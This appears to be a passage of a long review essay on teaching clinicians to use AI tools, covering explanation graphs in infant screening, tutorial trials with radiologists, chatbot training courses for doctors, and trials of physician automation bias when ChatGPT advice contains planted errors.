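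The tool gave the second infant a risk of 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried. One asked to see what in the video had led to that prediction. The developers had also watched the clinicians settle a disagreement by replaying ten seconds of film. They therefore built a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second stretch. The third infant's graph rose near the end, so the clinicians replayed that part and noticed a clenched fist. They knew that a clenched fist can be a sign of cerebral palsy but usually means nothing without other signs.

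The graph shows clinicians which stretches of film the model scored highly, but not why, so they use their own training to decide what the movement means. This was enough to make them willing to use the tool. It is less clear whether it improved their decisions, because nine in ten infants in the screening programme do not have cerebral palsy, and a tool and a clinician that both usually rate the risk as low will often agree.

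The eighth infant was a harder test because the tool gave a risk of 76%, but the clinicians had judged the risk to be low. One clinician first thought, "What did I miss?" She watched the video again and did a further assessment of the infant's movements, on which the infant did not do well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to watch the child more closely. They may have been sensibly cautious or starting to defer to the tool, and the study reports no later diagnosis that would settle the question.

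Sporsem and colleagues warn that clinicians may start to believe the tool reasons as they do, and then blame themselves whenever it disagrees with them. The graph also directs attention to the stretches the model scored highly, so it does little to help clinicians find signs the model missed. Two co-authors were also informants in the study, and one of them may profit from the tool.

### What a lesson should teach

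A lesson on explanations can start with the display, since participants in Singapore had trouble with its colours, numbers and axes. Clinicians should practise on the screens they will use and explain in their own words what each part means.

The harder skill is recognising whether an explanation contains anything to check. If a box on a chest X-ray marks a supposed collapsed lung, the radiologist can look for the edge of the lung inside the box. If a chart gives age, kidney disease and a previous stroke as the reasons for a high risk of heart attack, a doctor can check whether the patient's record is correct on those points. To confirm the prediction itself, she needs other evidence, such as further tests or the tool's record on similar patients. When a tool reports nothing abnormal, there may be no explanation to examine, and the clinician has to search the whole image as she would without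 the tool.

The practice cases should include sensible explanations for wrong answers and poor explanations for right ones. If every wrong answer in the lesson came with an absurd heatmap, clinicians would learn to accept anything that looked reasonable. The lesson should also teach clinicians who find a bad explanation to set the output aside, judge the case without it, and report the problem, because a model that uses bone density to detect pneumonia will mislead their colleagues too.

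Clinicians are unlikely to study every explanation closely. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested explanations that argued against the AI's answer. They reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% when they appeared only at times when users' trust was high, but helped less when they appeared every time, perhaps because people stopped examining them. A lesson could teach clinicians to record their own judgement first, as the Norwegian clinicians did, and to spend their time on cases where the tool disagrees with them or where serious harm would result if both were wrong.

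## Explaining versus questioning: two tutorials tested on radiologists

A tutorial can tell clinicians where a tool fails, or ask them what they expect and then correct their answers. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches with 20 doctors from seven Dutch medical centres. The group included eight chest radiologists, eight other radiologists, a nuclear radiologist and three trainees.

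The tool searched CT scans for lung nodules, small spots that may be harmless or an early cancer. Doctors had found the nodules by chance while examining the heart. The scans dated from 2008 to 2015, so the researchers knew what had happened to each patient over the next five years. All the patients had lung cancer.

### The tool and the two tutorials

The tool marked each nodule it found and highlighted in orange any it classed as malignant. It showed its confidence as a small bar graph and a number. For a malignant label, the number was the positive predictive value, which was 25% for low confidence, 30% for medium and 38% for high, so even a high-confidence malignant label was more likely to be wrong than right. Benign labels were correct 94% to over 99% of the time. The radiologists said afterwards that these numbers were hard to interpret.

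Half the participants also saw an explanation listing each nodule's diameter, solidity, edges and location. The other half saw only the tool's conclusions.

Both tutorials used the same three scans, which showed obvious cancers, false alarms and nodules the tool had missed. The "informative" tutorial explained the tool's abilities and common mistakes step by step. The "reflective" tutorial added four questions about the tool, with feedback on the answers. Ewals and colleagues expected the questions to improve radiologists' understanding of the tool, raise their trust in it and make them use its advice more often.

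After the tutorial, each radiologist read seven new scans. They reported the nodules they could see, estimated the probability of cancer, recommended a follow-up and rated their confidence in each answer. Then they saw the tool's output and could revise any of their answers. The tool had marked at least one real nodule on every scan and at least one false nodule on four of the seven.

### What changed

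Ewals and colleagues measured understanding with 11 questions about what the tool could and could not do, five on finding nodules and six on predicting cancer. Participants could answer "yes", "no" or "I do not know". The average score rose from 5.7 before the tutorial to 8.6 after it. Both tutorials produced a significant gain, and the difference between them was not significant. Scores did not change significantly after the seven scans.

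A second questionnaire measured trust through 12 statements such as "This model is trustworthy". Trust did not change significantly in the group as a whole, and the type of tutorial made no significant difference. Trust fell while participants were using the tool only among those who saw explanations (p = 0.02).

The 20 radiologists made 140 assessments in all. The table shows what they changed after seeing the tool's output.

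| Part of the assessment | Answers changed | Most common change | Confidence changed | Confidence rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodules reported | 27 | More nodules (23) | 82 | 75 |
| Probability of cancer | 32 | Higher (24) | 50 | 42 |
| Follow-up advice | 12 | Earlier (8) | 28 | 22 |

Neither the tutorial nor the explanations significantly affected how often radiologists changed an answer. The tool mostly made them more confident in what they already thought.

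Two experts had worked out the correct follow-up for each patient from the Fleischner guidelines, which set out when to scan a nodule again. The radiologists' advice was correct in 94 assessments without the tool and 100 with it, because seven wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong. If the tool had been as likely to harm as to help, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so this is only modest evidence of a benefit.

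Most of the errors were on three difficult scans, where correct answers rose from 19 to 23 out of 60, leaving 37 wrong. The choice of patients also favoured the tool. All of them had cancer, so earlier follow-up was appropriate, and anything that made radiologists more cautious would have tended to improve their scores. Among ordinary patients, most of whom don't have cancer, the same caution would lead to more unneeded scans. Everyone had taken a tutorial before the first reading, so the improvement from 94 to 100 measures the effect of the tool, not the tutorials.

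### Why lower trust may have been appropriate

Trust fell, although Ewals and colleagues had predicted that explanations would raise it. Some participants said this was because the tool gave different cancer predictions for nodules with the same listed size and shape. The listed features did not explain the difference, so the tool still seemed like a black box.

If the model was inconsistent, these radiologists had learned something true about it and were right to trust it less. Radiologists who saw no explanations had less chance to notice any inconsistency.

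However, two expert radiologists had written the explanations by hand, as descriptions of the nodules, and the participants did not know that the model hadn't produced them. The model analysed the scans directly, so it may have responded to real differences that the descriptions left out. In that case, the participants were right to doubt the explanation but had less reason to doubt the prediction.

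To decide between these possibilities, we would need to know whether the more sceptical radiologists were better at rejecting the tool's false nodules. Ewals and colleagues left that analysis for a larger study. The fall in trust could also be due to chance. They tested many outcomes, so a few p-values of 0.02 or 0.03 are to be expected.

### How far the results can be trusted

The study's main finding is the rise in understanding, but it had no comparison group that answered the questionnaire twice without taking a tutorial in between. Participants had seen all 11 questions before the tutorial, so they knew what to look out for, and some may have thought harder about the questions the second time. Scores stayed flat the third time, which suggests that repetition alone does little, though most of its effect could have come the second time.

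The scoring raises another doubt, because "I do not know" counted as wrong. A radiologist who became more willing to answer would score higher even without learning anything. In the most extreme case, all of the 5.3 points missing before the tutorial came from "I do not know" answers, and participants later guessed "yes" or "no" on those questions. They would have got half of them right and gained about 2.7 points, compared with the actual gain of 2.9.

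That extreme is unlikely, and most of the gain is probably real. Some of the early answers must have been mistakes, and people who have just watched the tool miss a nodule know that it can. But the questionnaire would be more informative if it counted wrong answers and "I do not know" separately, because wrongly believing that the tool finds every nodule is more dangerous than being unsure.

The comparison between the tutorials is much weaker. Ten people took each one, and the standard deviation of their scores afterward was 1.9 points. The study would have had an 80% chance of finding a significant difference only if one tutorial had an advantage of about 2.5 points. Even a perfect score of 11 is only 2.4 points above the average of 8.6, so the study had little chance of detecting a realistic benefit from the questions. To have the same 80% chance of detecting a one-point advantage, it would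 have needed about 57 people per tutorial.

The two tutorials were also more alike than their names suggest. Before the tutorial, everyone answered 11 questions about the tool without getting feedback, so the "informative" group had been made to think about its expectations too. Ewals and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have been clear enough on their own, or that radiologists reflect without being prompted. Either could be true, so the result doesn't show that questions are useless.

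The evidence for the four combinations of tutorial and display is weaker still, because each combination had only five people. Ewals and colleagues call the design quasi-experimental and do not say they assigned participants at random, so the groups may have differed from the start.

The study compared how radiologists behaved after two kinds of tutorial, but not how they behaved without one, so it can't show whether being taught about the tool changed how they used it. It also counted how often they changed their answers, which would not reveal whether a tutorial had taught them to accept more real nodules and fewer false ones.

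A short tutorial built on three scans probably taught radiologists facts about an AI tool that they did not learn by using it on seven more scans. Other questions about the tutorials remain open.

### The case for asking questions

Research on learning gives good reason to expect questions to help. *The Use of Retrieval Practice in the Health Professions*, a 2025 review, describes extensive evidence that recalling information strengthens memory and comprehension. Tests also show learners what they need to study again. Yet people seldom choose to learn this way. According to *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* (2023), students often prefer rereading, which is less effective. Medical students who test themselves more do better in their first year and on licensing exams, though this may be because more motivated students also study more in other ways.

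Ewals and colleagues gave the questionnaire straight after the tutorial and again after seven scans. If questions mainly help people remember, this was too early to detect a delayed benefit. Such a benefit would matter to a radiologist who starts using a tool three weeks after the training and needs to remember its weaknesses then.

Questions may also work best combined with explanation. *Your teaching strategy matters* (2017), on teaching health students to find and judge information, cites research in which students learned more from working on a problem together and then hearing the teacher explain it than from either activity by itself. The reflective tutorial similarly combined questions with explanation, but its learners worked individually and answered only four questions.

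Interactive teaching tends to take longer, which makes fair comparisons difficult. In a 2026 randomised trial, *Knowledge Acquisition, Case Discussion, and Engagement in Health Professional Students*, students who questioned a simulated patient gained more knowledge in the short term than students who read the same case on paper. The trial could not separate the effect of interaction from that of extra time spent on the case. A hospital choosing between a ten-minute slide deck and a twenty-minute quiz would want to know how well a twenty-minute slide deck would work.

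### Feedback during practice

The radiologists' understanding may have stopped improving because they received no corrections while reading the seven scans. Ewals and colleagues describe no feedback at that stage, so a radiologist who wrongly dismissed a nodule the tool had marked would have moved on to the next scan without learning of the mistake.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed 74 studies of human-AI teams, on tasks ranging from classifying images to predicting house prices. A typical study gave people 30 cases in one session, with no practice and without telling them the correct answers. Only ten studies had any condition in which participants learned the correct answer after each case.

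The table compares how well people with AI did with how well the people or the AI did alone, whichever was better. Differences are in standard deviations, and a negative number means the combination did worse.

| Studies | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Those that explained the AI's output | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

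Explanations were associated with clearly worse results when people got no feedback and with better results when they did, though the range in brackets for the second estimate includes zero and the estimate is based on only 24 of the 370 results. A plausible reason is that people can learn how much to trust a convincing explanation only by finding out how often it accompanies a wrong answer.

None of the 74 studies tested the effect of feedback by giving it to only some participants. Researchers who provide feedback may also choose easier tasks or better tools, so Berger and colleagues rightly call for experiments. Still, their results support including the correct answers in a tutorial's practice cases, which takes little effort.

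### When feedback does not teach

Feedback can fail even when it is immediate and accurate. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 physicians to treat 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and learned at once whether the patient had recovered.

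They gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the right answer for both was 50.

The physicians' own treatment decisions helped hide the error. At those treatment rates, a physician would see about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover, but only about 14 of the other 30. The second group did worse because fewer of them got the drug, but the difference makes the label look right. To notice the error, the physician would have to compare only the treated patients in each group and keep count over 60 cases.

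In a second experiment with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still rated its effectiveness at 68 for one group and 47 for the other. Vinas and colleagues point out that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable when the doctors knew nothing else about the disease. Real patients, however, come with histories and test results. Still, the experiment casts doubt on the idea that clinicians will discover a tool's faults simply by using it and observing the results.

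A summary of past results would save clinicians from having to tally them themselves. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* with eight radiologists looking for prostate cancer on MRI scans. The radiologists first read 75 cases alone and then with AI advice. On average, the AI was correct in about 52 cases, and the radiologists were correct in about 47 alone and about 50 with the AI. At least a month later, each radiologist saw these figures for their own readings, answered a question to check that they had read them, and went on to another 100 cases.

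Fifty of those cases were repeats, which allow a direct comparison. The radiologists' AUC with AI was 0.711 before the feedback and 0.708 after it, while the AI alone scored 0.763. They followed the AI more often the second time, but Chen and colleagues had also begun to show its answer immediately, without first asking for the radiologist's own opinion. This new procedure could have caused the increase, and it could also have masked a benefit from the feedback.

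Overall figures like these don't show which kinds of case the AI gets wrong. A tutorial could show this by grouping its practice cases, for instance by presenting ten nodules next to blood vessels and stating how many the tool got right. Neither experiment tested this kind of grouping, which is close to what IntegrAI does with its regions.

### AI courses for clinicians

Direct comparisons of passive and interactive AI training for clinicians are hard to find, even in the 2025 and 2026 literature. *Assessing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence education and training for healthcare workers* (Woods, Lyons and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies published up to August 2024, covering 27 programmes and about 2,160 learners. The programmes ranged from a 30-minute presentation to three-month courses, and some included hands-on work. None of the studies was a randomised trial. Most surveyed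 learners before and after training, and none showed a change in how an organisation worked or a benefit to patients.

More recent studies are larger but have the same problem. *Empowering nursing students during AI era* (2026) followed 1,000 Egyptian nursing students through a ten-session course. Their knowledge scores rose from 15 to 30 out of 32, and their acceptance of AI rose from 67 to 122 out of 136. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show which part of the course mattered.

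Some of the evidence concerns using AI to teach radiology rather than teaching clinicians to use AI. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a review from November 2026, describes a trial in which 12 trainees learned to read breast ultrasound. Those who practised with AI software scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. The trial did not test whether the trainees knew when the software was wrong.

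General tests of AI knowledge have a similar limit, because a radiologist could get full marks and still not know that her hospital's tool confuses blood vessels with nodules. *Quantifying the AI readiness gap* (2026) offers a validated test for radiotherapy staff, and found that workshops and formal degrees were associated with comparable scores. A validated test is better than a questionnaire written for a single study, like the one in the Dutch experiment, but it still has this limit if it covers only general knowledge.

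The missing comparison could be inexpensive. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a 30-minute workshop in which trainee doctors at an American hospital practised with a chatbot of their choice. The workshop replaced a required teaching session, and a different thirteenth of the trainees attended each month. A hospital with a similar timetable could teach the workshop in some months and give a lecture of the same length in the others, choosing the order at random, and then test both groups on the same cases a few weeks later.

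## Courses for doctors who use chatbots, 2024 to 2026

The nodule tool that the Dutch radiologists learned about did one task, so a tutorial could list its common mistakes and show them on three scans. A doctor might use a chatbot for tasks as different as suggesting a diagnosis and drafting a letter, and no single sensitivity or false alarm rate covers both. Many doctors use chatbots without any instruction. All 25 oncologists who answered a 2026 survey in Luxembourg, *Oncologists' knowledge, attitudes and needs about artificial intelligence in clinical oncology*, had used an LLM, and 22 had no formal training in AI. Five used one to support clinical decisions.

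### What a chatbot changes

A chatbot's answer depends on the question, whereas the nodule tool marks the same scan the same way for every user. Berghea, Berghea and colleagues (2025), in *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries*, reviewed research on medical chatbots and linked much of the disagreement between studies to how the researchers had worded their prompts, the instructions and questions typed into the chatbot. A doctor who asks "Could this be reflux?" may get a less useful answer than one who enters the whole history and asks for several possible causes, with the evidence against each. The error rate therefore depends partly on the user's skill, which a course could improve.

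Chatbots can also state falsehoods as fluently as facts, which researchers call hallucination. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a test in which Omar and colleagues wrote 300 patient cases, each containing one false detail, such as an invented laboratory value. Six LLMs produced 5,400 answers. Depending on the model and the prompt, 50% to 82% of the answers elaborated on the false detail instead of questioning it. A prompt written to reduce the problem cut the average from 66% to 44%. Even with such a prompt, a doctor who mistypes a potassium level could get a confident discussion of a problem the patient doesn't have.

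### The trial that pointed to training

Most of the interest in chatbot courses goes back to an American trial that tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 improved doctors' diagnostic reasoning. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, recruited 50 physicians in late 2023 and gave them an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their normal reference sources, and the other half had only those sources. For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders scored these answers without knowing which group each physician was in.

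The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 points worse to 8 points better. When the researchers entered the cases into GPT-4 themselves, using a prompt they had refined beforehand, it scored 92%.

A doctor who copied the answers the researchers got from GPT-4 would have outscored most of the participants. Goh and colleagues suggested that the quality of the prompts might explain this, and that training clinicians to write better ones might help. Of the 50 physicians, 29 had little practice with the chatbot: they had used it at most once or used it less than once a month. Those who used it more often gained 5 points from it, while the others lost half a point, but both estimates were too imprecise for the difference to mean much.

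Poor prompting was only one possible explanation. Sánchez lists two others, that physicians stuck to their first ideas and that they dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted those ideas, and notes that the trial tested none of the three. A lesson on prompts would not help a doctor who gets the right answer from the chatbot and then rejects it.

If prompts are the problem, hospitals could write them for doctors instead of training doctors to write their own. Goh and colleagues mention this option. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a similar approach, in which researchers built a version of GPT-4 with standing instructions for working through a case with a clinician.

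### Twenty hours of training in Pakistan

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), led a trial of doctors trained to use large language models. His team first described it in a preprint, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, and published it in *Nature Health* in 2026.

The team trained 60 licensed physicians, then randomly assigned them to use conventional resources with or without GPT-4o (a successor to GPT-4). The physicians had 75 minutes for up to six cases, and graders scored their reasoning much as in the American trial. Among the 58 who finished, the average score was 71.4% with GPT-4o and 42.6% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 27.5 points (confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). The two groups spent about the same time on each case.

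LUMS says that the training lasted 20 hours and included how to recognise when the AI is wrong. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), required at least ten hours on using ChatGPT-4o, writing prompts and evaluating the output. The course was about one product and was far longer than any of the tutorials on imaging tools.

It is tempting to set the two trials side by side and credit the course with the difference.

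| Average score | American trial (no course) | Pakistani trial (20-hour course) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, conventional resources | 74% | 43% |
| Physicians with the chatbot | 76% | 71% |
| Chatbot alone | 92% | about 83% |

The American figures are medians and the Pakistani ones are means. Qazi's team reported that GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, and the 83% comes from adding that difference to the physicians' score.

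Access to the chatbot closed about a ninth of the gap between the physicians and the model in the American trial, and about seven-tenths in the Pakistani trial. Training may have taught the Pakistani physicians to make use of good answers, but the trials differed in other ways. The Pakistani physicians started 31 points lower, and doctors who are unsure of a case have more reason to accept advice. Even with training and GPT-4o, they scored slightly below the American physicians who had no chatbot, so their large gain partly reflects how much room they had to improve. The trials also used different models and took place more than a year apart, when familiarity with chatbots was growing quickly.

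A high score also doesn't show that physicians used the advice critically, because copying every answer would have earned them about 83%. They clearly didn't copy every answer, though. LUMS reports that physicians did better than the AI in 31% of cases, and Qazi says these involved warning signs and facts about the patient's situation that the AI seems to have missed. Some of that 31% may only be ordinary variation in grading, but those cases would make good teaching material.

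Both groups had taken the course, so the random assignment provides convincing evidence that access to GPT-4o helped these trained physicians. The trial could not measure what the training added, because it included no untrained physicians for comparison. Qazi's team writes that the results underscore a "critical need for AI education", and LUMS says they suggest that access alone is not enough. Both may well be right, but the trial did not test either claim.

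### A 90-minute course for 326 physicians

A much shorter course produced a gain that looks almost as large. Qunaibi, Al-Qaaneh and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners*, tested general practitioners and internists from 39 countries. The physicians first took a multiple-choice test without a chatbot. They then watched a 90-minute recorded course and took a second test, in which they could use GPT-4. About half started with one set of questions and the rest with another, and they swapped sets for the second test so that nobody saw the same question twice.

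The course introduced uses of AI in diagnosis, treatment, prediction and triage, with short segments on privacy, adjusting chatbot account settings and using AI in clinical reasoning. It taught physicians to examine the reasons behind an answer before accepting it.

| | Before the course, no chatbot | After the course, with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 56.9% | 77.6% |
| Physicians who passed (80% or more) | 21 of 326 (6.4%) | 191 of 326 (58.6%) |
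| Average time for the whole test | 40 minutes | 42 minutes |

General practitioners gained about 24 points and internists about 14, probably because the internists had started higher.

Physicians had both the course and GPT-4 for the second test but neither for the first, so the 21-point gain is the combined effect of the two. If the average physician would have scored 75% with GPT-4 and no course, the course would have added fewer than 3 points, and the results would look the same. GPT-4 alone might have done well, since the researchers chose it partly because GPT models are good at medical exam questions. They don't report its own score on the test, which would have been useful and easy to add.

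Qunaibi and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of the training from that of the chatbot, but they argue that the chatbot alone is unlikely to explain the gain, citing the American trial, where access made little difference. However, that trial asked for written reasoning about difficult cases, and other trials have found that access helps. In one with 92 physicians, described in *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised scores on treatment decisions by 6.5 points. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students tried to diagnose joint and immune diseases. Those with ChatGPT-4o named the right disease 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. That trial set out to test the chatbot, not a course, and its gain was larger than either gain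 after training.

The physicians in the 90-minute study also became more confident in AI. The share who believed it is right more than 80% of the time in diagnosis and treatment nearly tripled. The study did not measure how often AI is right on the questions these physicians ask, so it is unclear whether the added confidence is warranted. Only 326 of the 1,665 eligible physicians completed the course and both tests, and they were probably keener on AI than most.

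### The missing comparison

To find out what a course adds, researchers would have to give every participant the chatbot and randomly assign only some to take the course. As of late 2026, no published trial with doctors appears to have done this.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing pediatric asthma management in underdeveloped regions through ChatGPT training for doctors*, came closest to isolating the effect of teaching, because they assigned it at random. They recruited 192 Chinese doctors and gave one group a five-minute lesson in using ChatGPT and the other a five-minute lesson in searching the medical literature. Before the lessons, the doctors averaged 50 points out of 100 on a test about childhood asthma. When they repeated the test afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 72 and the literature group 50. But only the ChatGPT group could use ChatGPT in the second test, so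 the effect of the lesson again can't be separated from the effect of the tool.

| Study | Group with the chatbot | Compared with | The difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | No course | No course, no chatbot | Access, for untrained doctors |
| Qazi's team | 20-hour course | 20-hour course, no chatbot | Access, for trained doctors |
| Qunaibi and colleagues | 90-minute course | The same doctors earlier, with neither | Course and access together |
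| Zhang and colleagues | 5-minute lesson | 5-minute lesson on literature, no chatbot | Lesson and access together |

Five minutes of teaching went with a gain of about 22 points, an hour and a half with 21, and 20 hours with about 28. The tests were too different for a proper comparison, but this is hardly the pattern one would expect if the teaching did most of the work. Access to the chatbot is the simplest explanation for much of all three gains. (Two later trials, one with planted errors and one that tested cues to make physicians more careful, also enrolled only physicians who had already had AI training.)

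The five-minute lesson does seem to have changed the doctors' habits. Two weeks later, 62% of those who had received it were using ChatGPT, compared with 4% of the others. The four most common uses were paperwork, literature searches, translating and polishing text, and writing theses. The lesson had been tested on asthma questions, but the doctors mostly used ChatGPT for writing and research, where they would need to know about different mistakes, such as invented references.

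*Effectiveness and students’ perception of tutor-guided AI navigation in undergraduate medical education*, a Sri Lankan study, compared two groups of medical students who used ChatGPT. A tutor guided 59 of them through a 90-minute session, supplying prompts and helping them criticise the answers, while the other 28 used the chatbot on their own. However, the researchers grouped students by timetable and willingness to take part, and they tested knowledge of obstetrics and gynaecology. A student could do well on that test because the tutor had chosen good prompts, without getting better at writing or checking prompts.

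Qunaibi and colleagues thought a comparison group without the course was impractical, because few physicians would take long tests without getting the course in return. A study could avoid this problem by giving everyone the course, but at different times. All the physicians would first take a test unaided. Half, chosen at random, would then take the course before the chatbot test, and the other half would take the course after it. Every physician would do the same work and receive the same teaching, and the difference between the two halves on the chatbot test would show the effect of the course.

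Such a trial would need to be fairly large. Goh and colleagues calculated that 50 physicians were enough to detect a difference of 8 points. Detecting half that difference takes roughly four times as many, so a trial of a course that adds 4 points would need about 200 physicians, fewer than the 326 that Qunaibi and colleagues had.

### A curriculum from Singapore

Medical schools have also had to decide what to teach. Chang Cai, Gaoxia Zhu and colleagues (2026), from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, give a detailed answer in *A Competency Framework for Medical AI Education*. They adapted a general AI framework from UNESCO, the United Nations education agency, and refined it with 24 hospital administrators, clinicians and university teachers.

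The framework covers six areas: patient-centred care, ethics and transparency, data privacy, technical skill, bias and health equity, and generative AI, which includes chatbots. Each has four levels taken from Miller's pyramid, a standard scheme in medical education. A student first knows the facts, then knows how to apply them, then shows the skill in a simulation, and finally uses it in practice. For chatbots, this means learning what they can and cannot do, recognising the risk of hallucination, checking outputs in set tasks, and finally verifying outputs before using them in patients' care.

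The team turned the framework into five modules, and nine educators approved the content, aims, activities, materials and assessment of each. In the unusually concrete module on generative AI, students write prompts for clinical tasks, search the answers for unsupported claims and study cases in which a chatbot gave wrong medical advice. They must also record an answer's limitations and justify how they checked it. These tasks are much closer to the skill a doctor needs than a quiz on how LLMs work. The highest level is less convincing, because the course assesses it through a group project, whereas Miller's final step means performance with real patients.

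Nobody has reported how well the chatbot module works. The team tested only the technical module, in a one-day workshop for 28 medical students in July 2025. The workshop included lectures, practical sessions and group presentations, and the instructors noticed that students found some of the machine learning difficult. Fifteen students answered a survey afterwards. On five-point scales, they averaged 4.0 for satisfaction, between 3.8 and 4.05 for different kinds of engagement, and 3.63 for confidence. The team did not test skills before or after the workshop, so the results show that volunteers liked it but not what they learned. The researchers call this preliminary evidence that the module is feasible.

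Liu, Chen and colleagues taught a larger course in Taiwan that included practice with a chatbot (*Integrating Generative AI Into Clinical Reasoning Education for Medical Students*, 2026). In a three-hour workshop during a required hospital rotation, medical students practised writing prompts and compared ChatGPT's answers with UpToDate and DynaMed, two reference works that doctors use to look up evidence. The 139 students who completed the questionnaires rated their own AI literacy considerably higher afterwards, but the study had no comparison group and did not test whether students could catch a wrong answer.

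### General lessons and lessons about one tool

*An Introduction to AI for Clinicians* (2026), a written tutorial, is a good example of general AI literacy training. It uses a small table of drug levels and kidney function to explain how a model learns from labelled data. It then defines the loss function, a measure of how far the model's predictions are from the true values, and shows how training reduces it step by step. The tutorial also covers bias, privacy and hallucination. None of it depends on a particular product, so most of it will still apply when a hospital changes supplier.

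Like the general tests of AI knowledge, though, such a tutorial doesn't cover the errors the tool makes in a doctor's own hospital. To teach those errors for a chatbot, the hospital first has to pick a task. It might have the chatbot shorten 200 old discharge summaries using a fixed prompt, then count how many of the shortened versions leave out an allergy or a change of medication. If 6 do, the lesson can include that count and all 6 examples. The result applies only to that task and prompt, and like any lesson about errors it can go out of date when the model changes, which happens quickly with chatbots. ChatGPT moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o during the 13 months of the Taiwanese workshop, and much stronger models have since replaced both.

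Checking a chatbot's answers is the strongest candidate for general teaching because the skill carries over from one model to the next. Colson and Ballard (2026), in *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education*, propose a framework for checking an answer one claim at a time. For example, a chatbot might recommend a drug, give a dose and add that a guideline supports both. The drug may be right but the dose wrong, or the guideline may not cover this kind of patient. A doctor who judges the answer as a whole could easily miss either error.

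Courses need to teach doctors to check what a source says, as well as whether an answer cites one. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) examined 736 answers physicians gave with and without an LLM. When the physician's own answer was wrong and the LLM's was right, the physician switched to the right answer 34% of the time if the LLM's advice had no supporting citation and 77% of the time if it had one. When the physician was right and the LLM was wrong, the physician resisted the wrong advice 92% of the time without a citation but only 35% of the time with one. The cited answers may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole difference. But a doctor taught to trust answers with references would have accepted the wrong advice that came with citations. Practice cases should therefore attach real references to wrong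 advice and require students to open the reference and find the sentence that settles the question.

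## What trained doctors and students do when the AI is wrong

Qazi's team in Lahore had found that trained physicians did much better with GPT-4o than without it. In the summer of 2025, the team gave similar physicians advice that was sometimes wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 of them, who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to critically evaluate a chatbot's output.

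Each physician had 75 minutes for six invented cases and could choose whether to open a ChatGPT-4o recommendation for each one. Half the physicians got ChatGPT's recommendations without added errors. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. According to the trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were meant to be subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should be able to identify them.

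Three graders scored the answers much as in the earlier trial, without knowing which group they came from.

| | Correct advice on all six cases | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

*Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025) originally planned to recruit 50 physicians, enough to detect a difference of 8 points. The actual trial was slightly smaller, but the effect was large enough to be clear anyway.

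### What a loss of 14 points means

The scores average all six cases, but only three contained errors. If those errors did not affect scores on the other three, the loss on the altered cases was about 28 points. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT. If the participants who did not consult it lost nothing, those who did lost about 40 points on the altered cases.

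These figures are rough, because a physician who noticed an error in one case might have rejected good advice in the next, and some of the loss would then come from the unaltered cases. If all of the loss came from the altered cases, the unadjusted figures imply that physicians still diagnosed about 62% of those cases correctly, so they were not simply copying the AI's advice.

The comparison group had correct advice, which is easy to overlook. Patel, a physician who discussed the trial in the newsletter AI-Rx, described the 14 points as a reduction from exposure to AI. But both groups had AI. Physicians with flawed advice lost the help that the others received, and some were also misled. The trial cannot separate these two effects because nobody worked without ChatGPT. In the team's earlier trial, trained physicians without a chatbot scored only 43%, so even the altered cases here may have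 gone no worse than they would have without any advice. (The two trials may have differed in the difficulty of their cases, so this is only a possibility.)

Still, losing the AI's correct advice is unlikely to explain the whole drop in scores, since the researchers chose errors that trained doctors should be able to spot. Automation bias probably persisted after the 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained group, so we don't know whether training reduced the bias.

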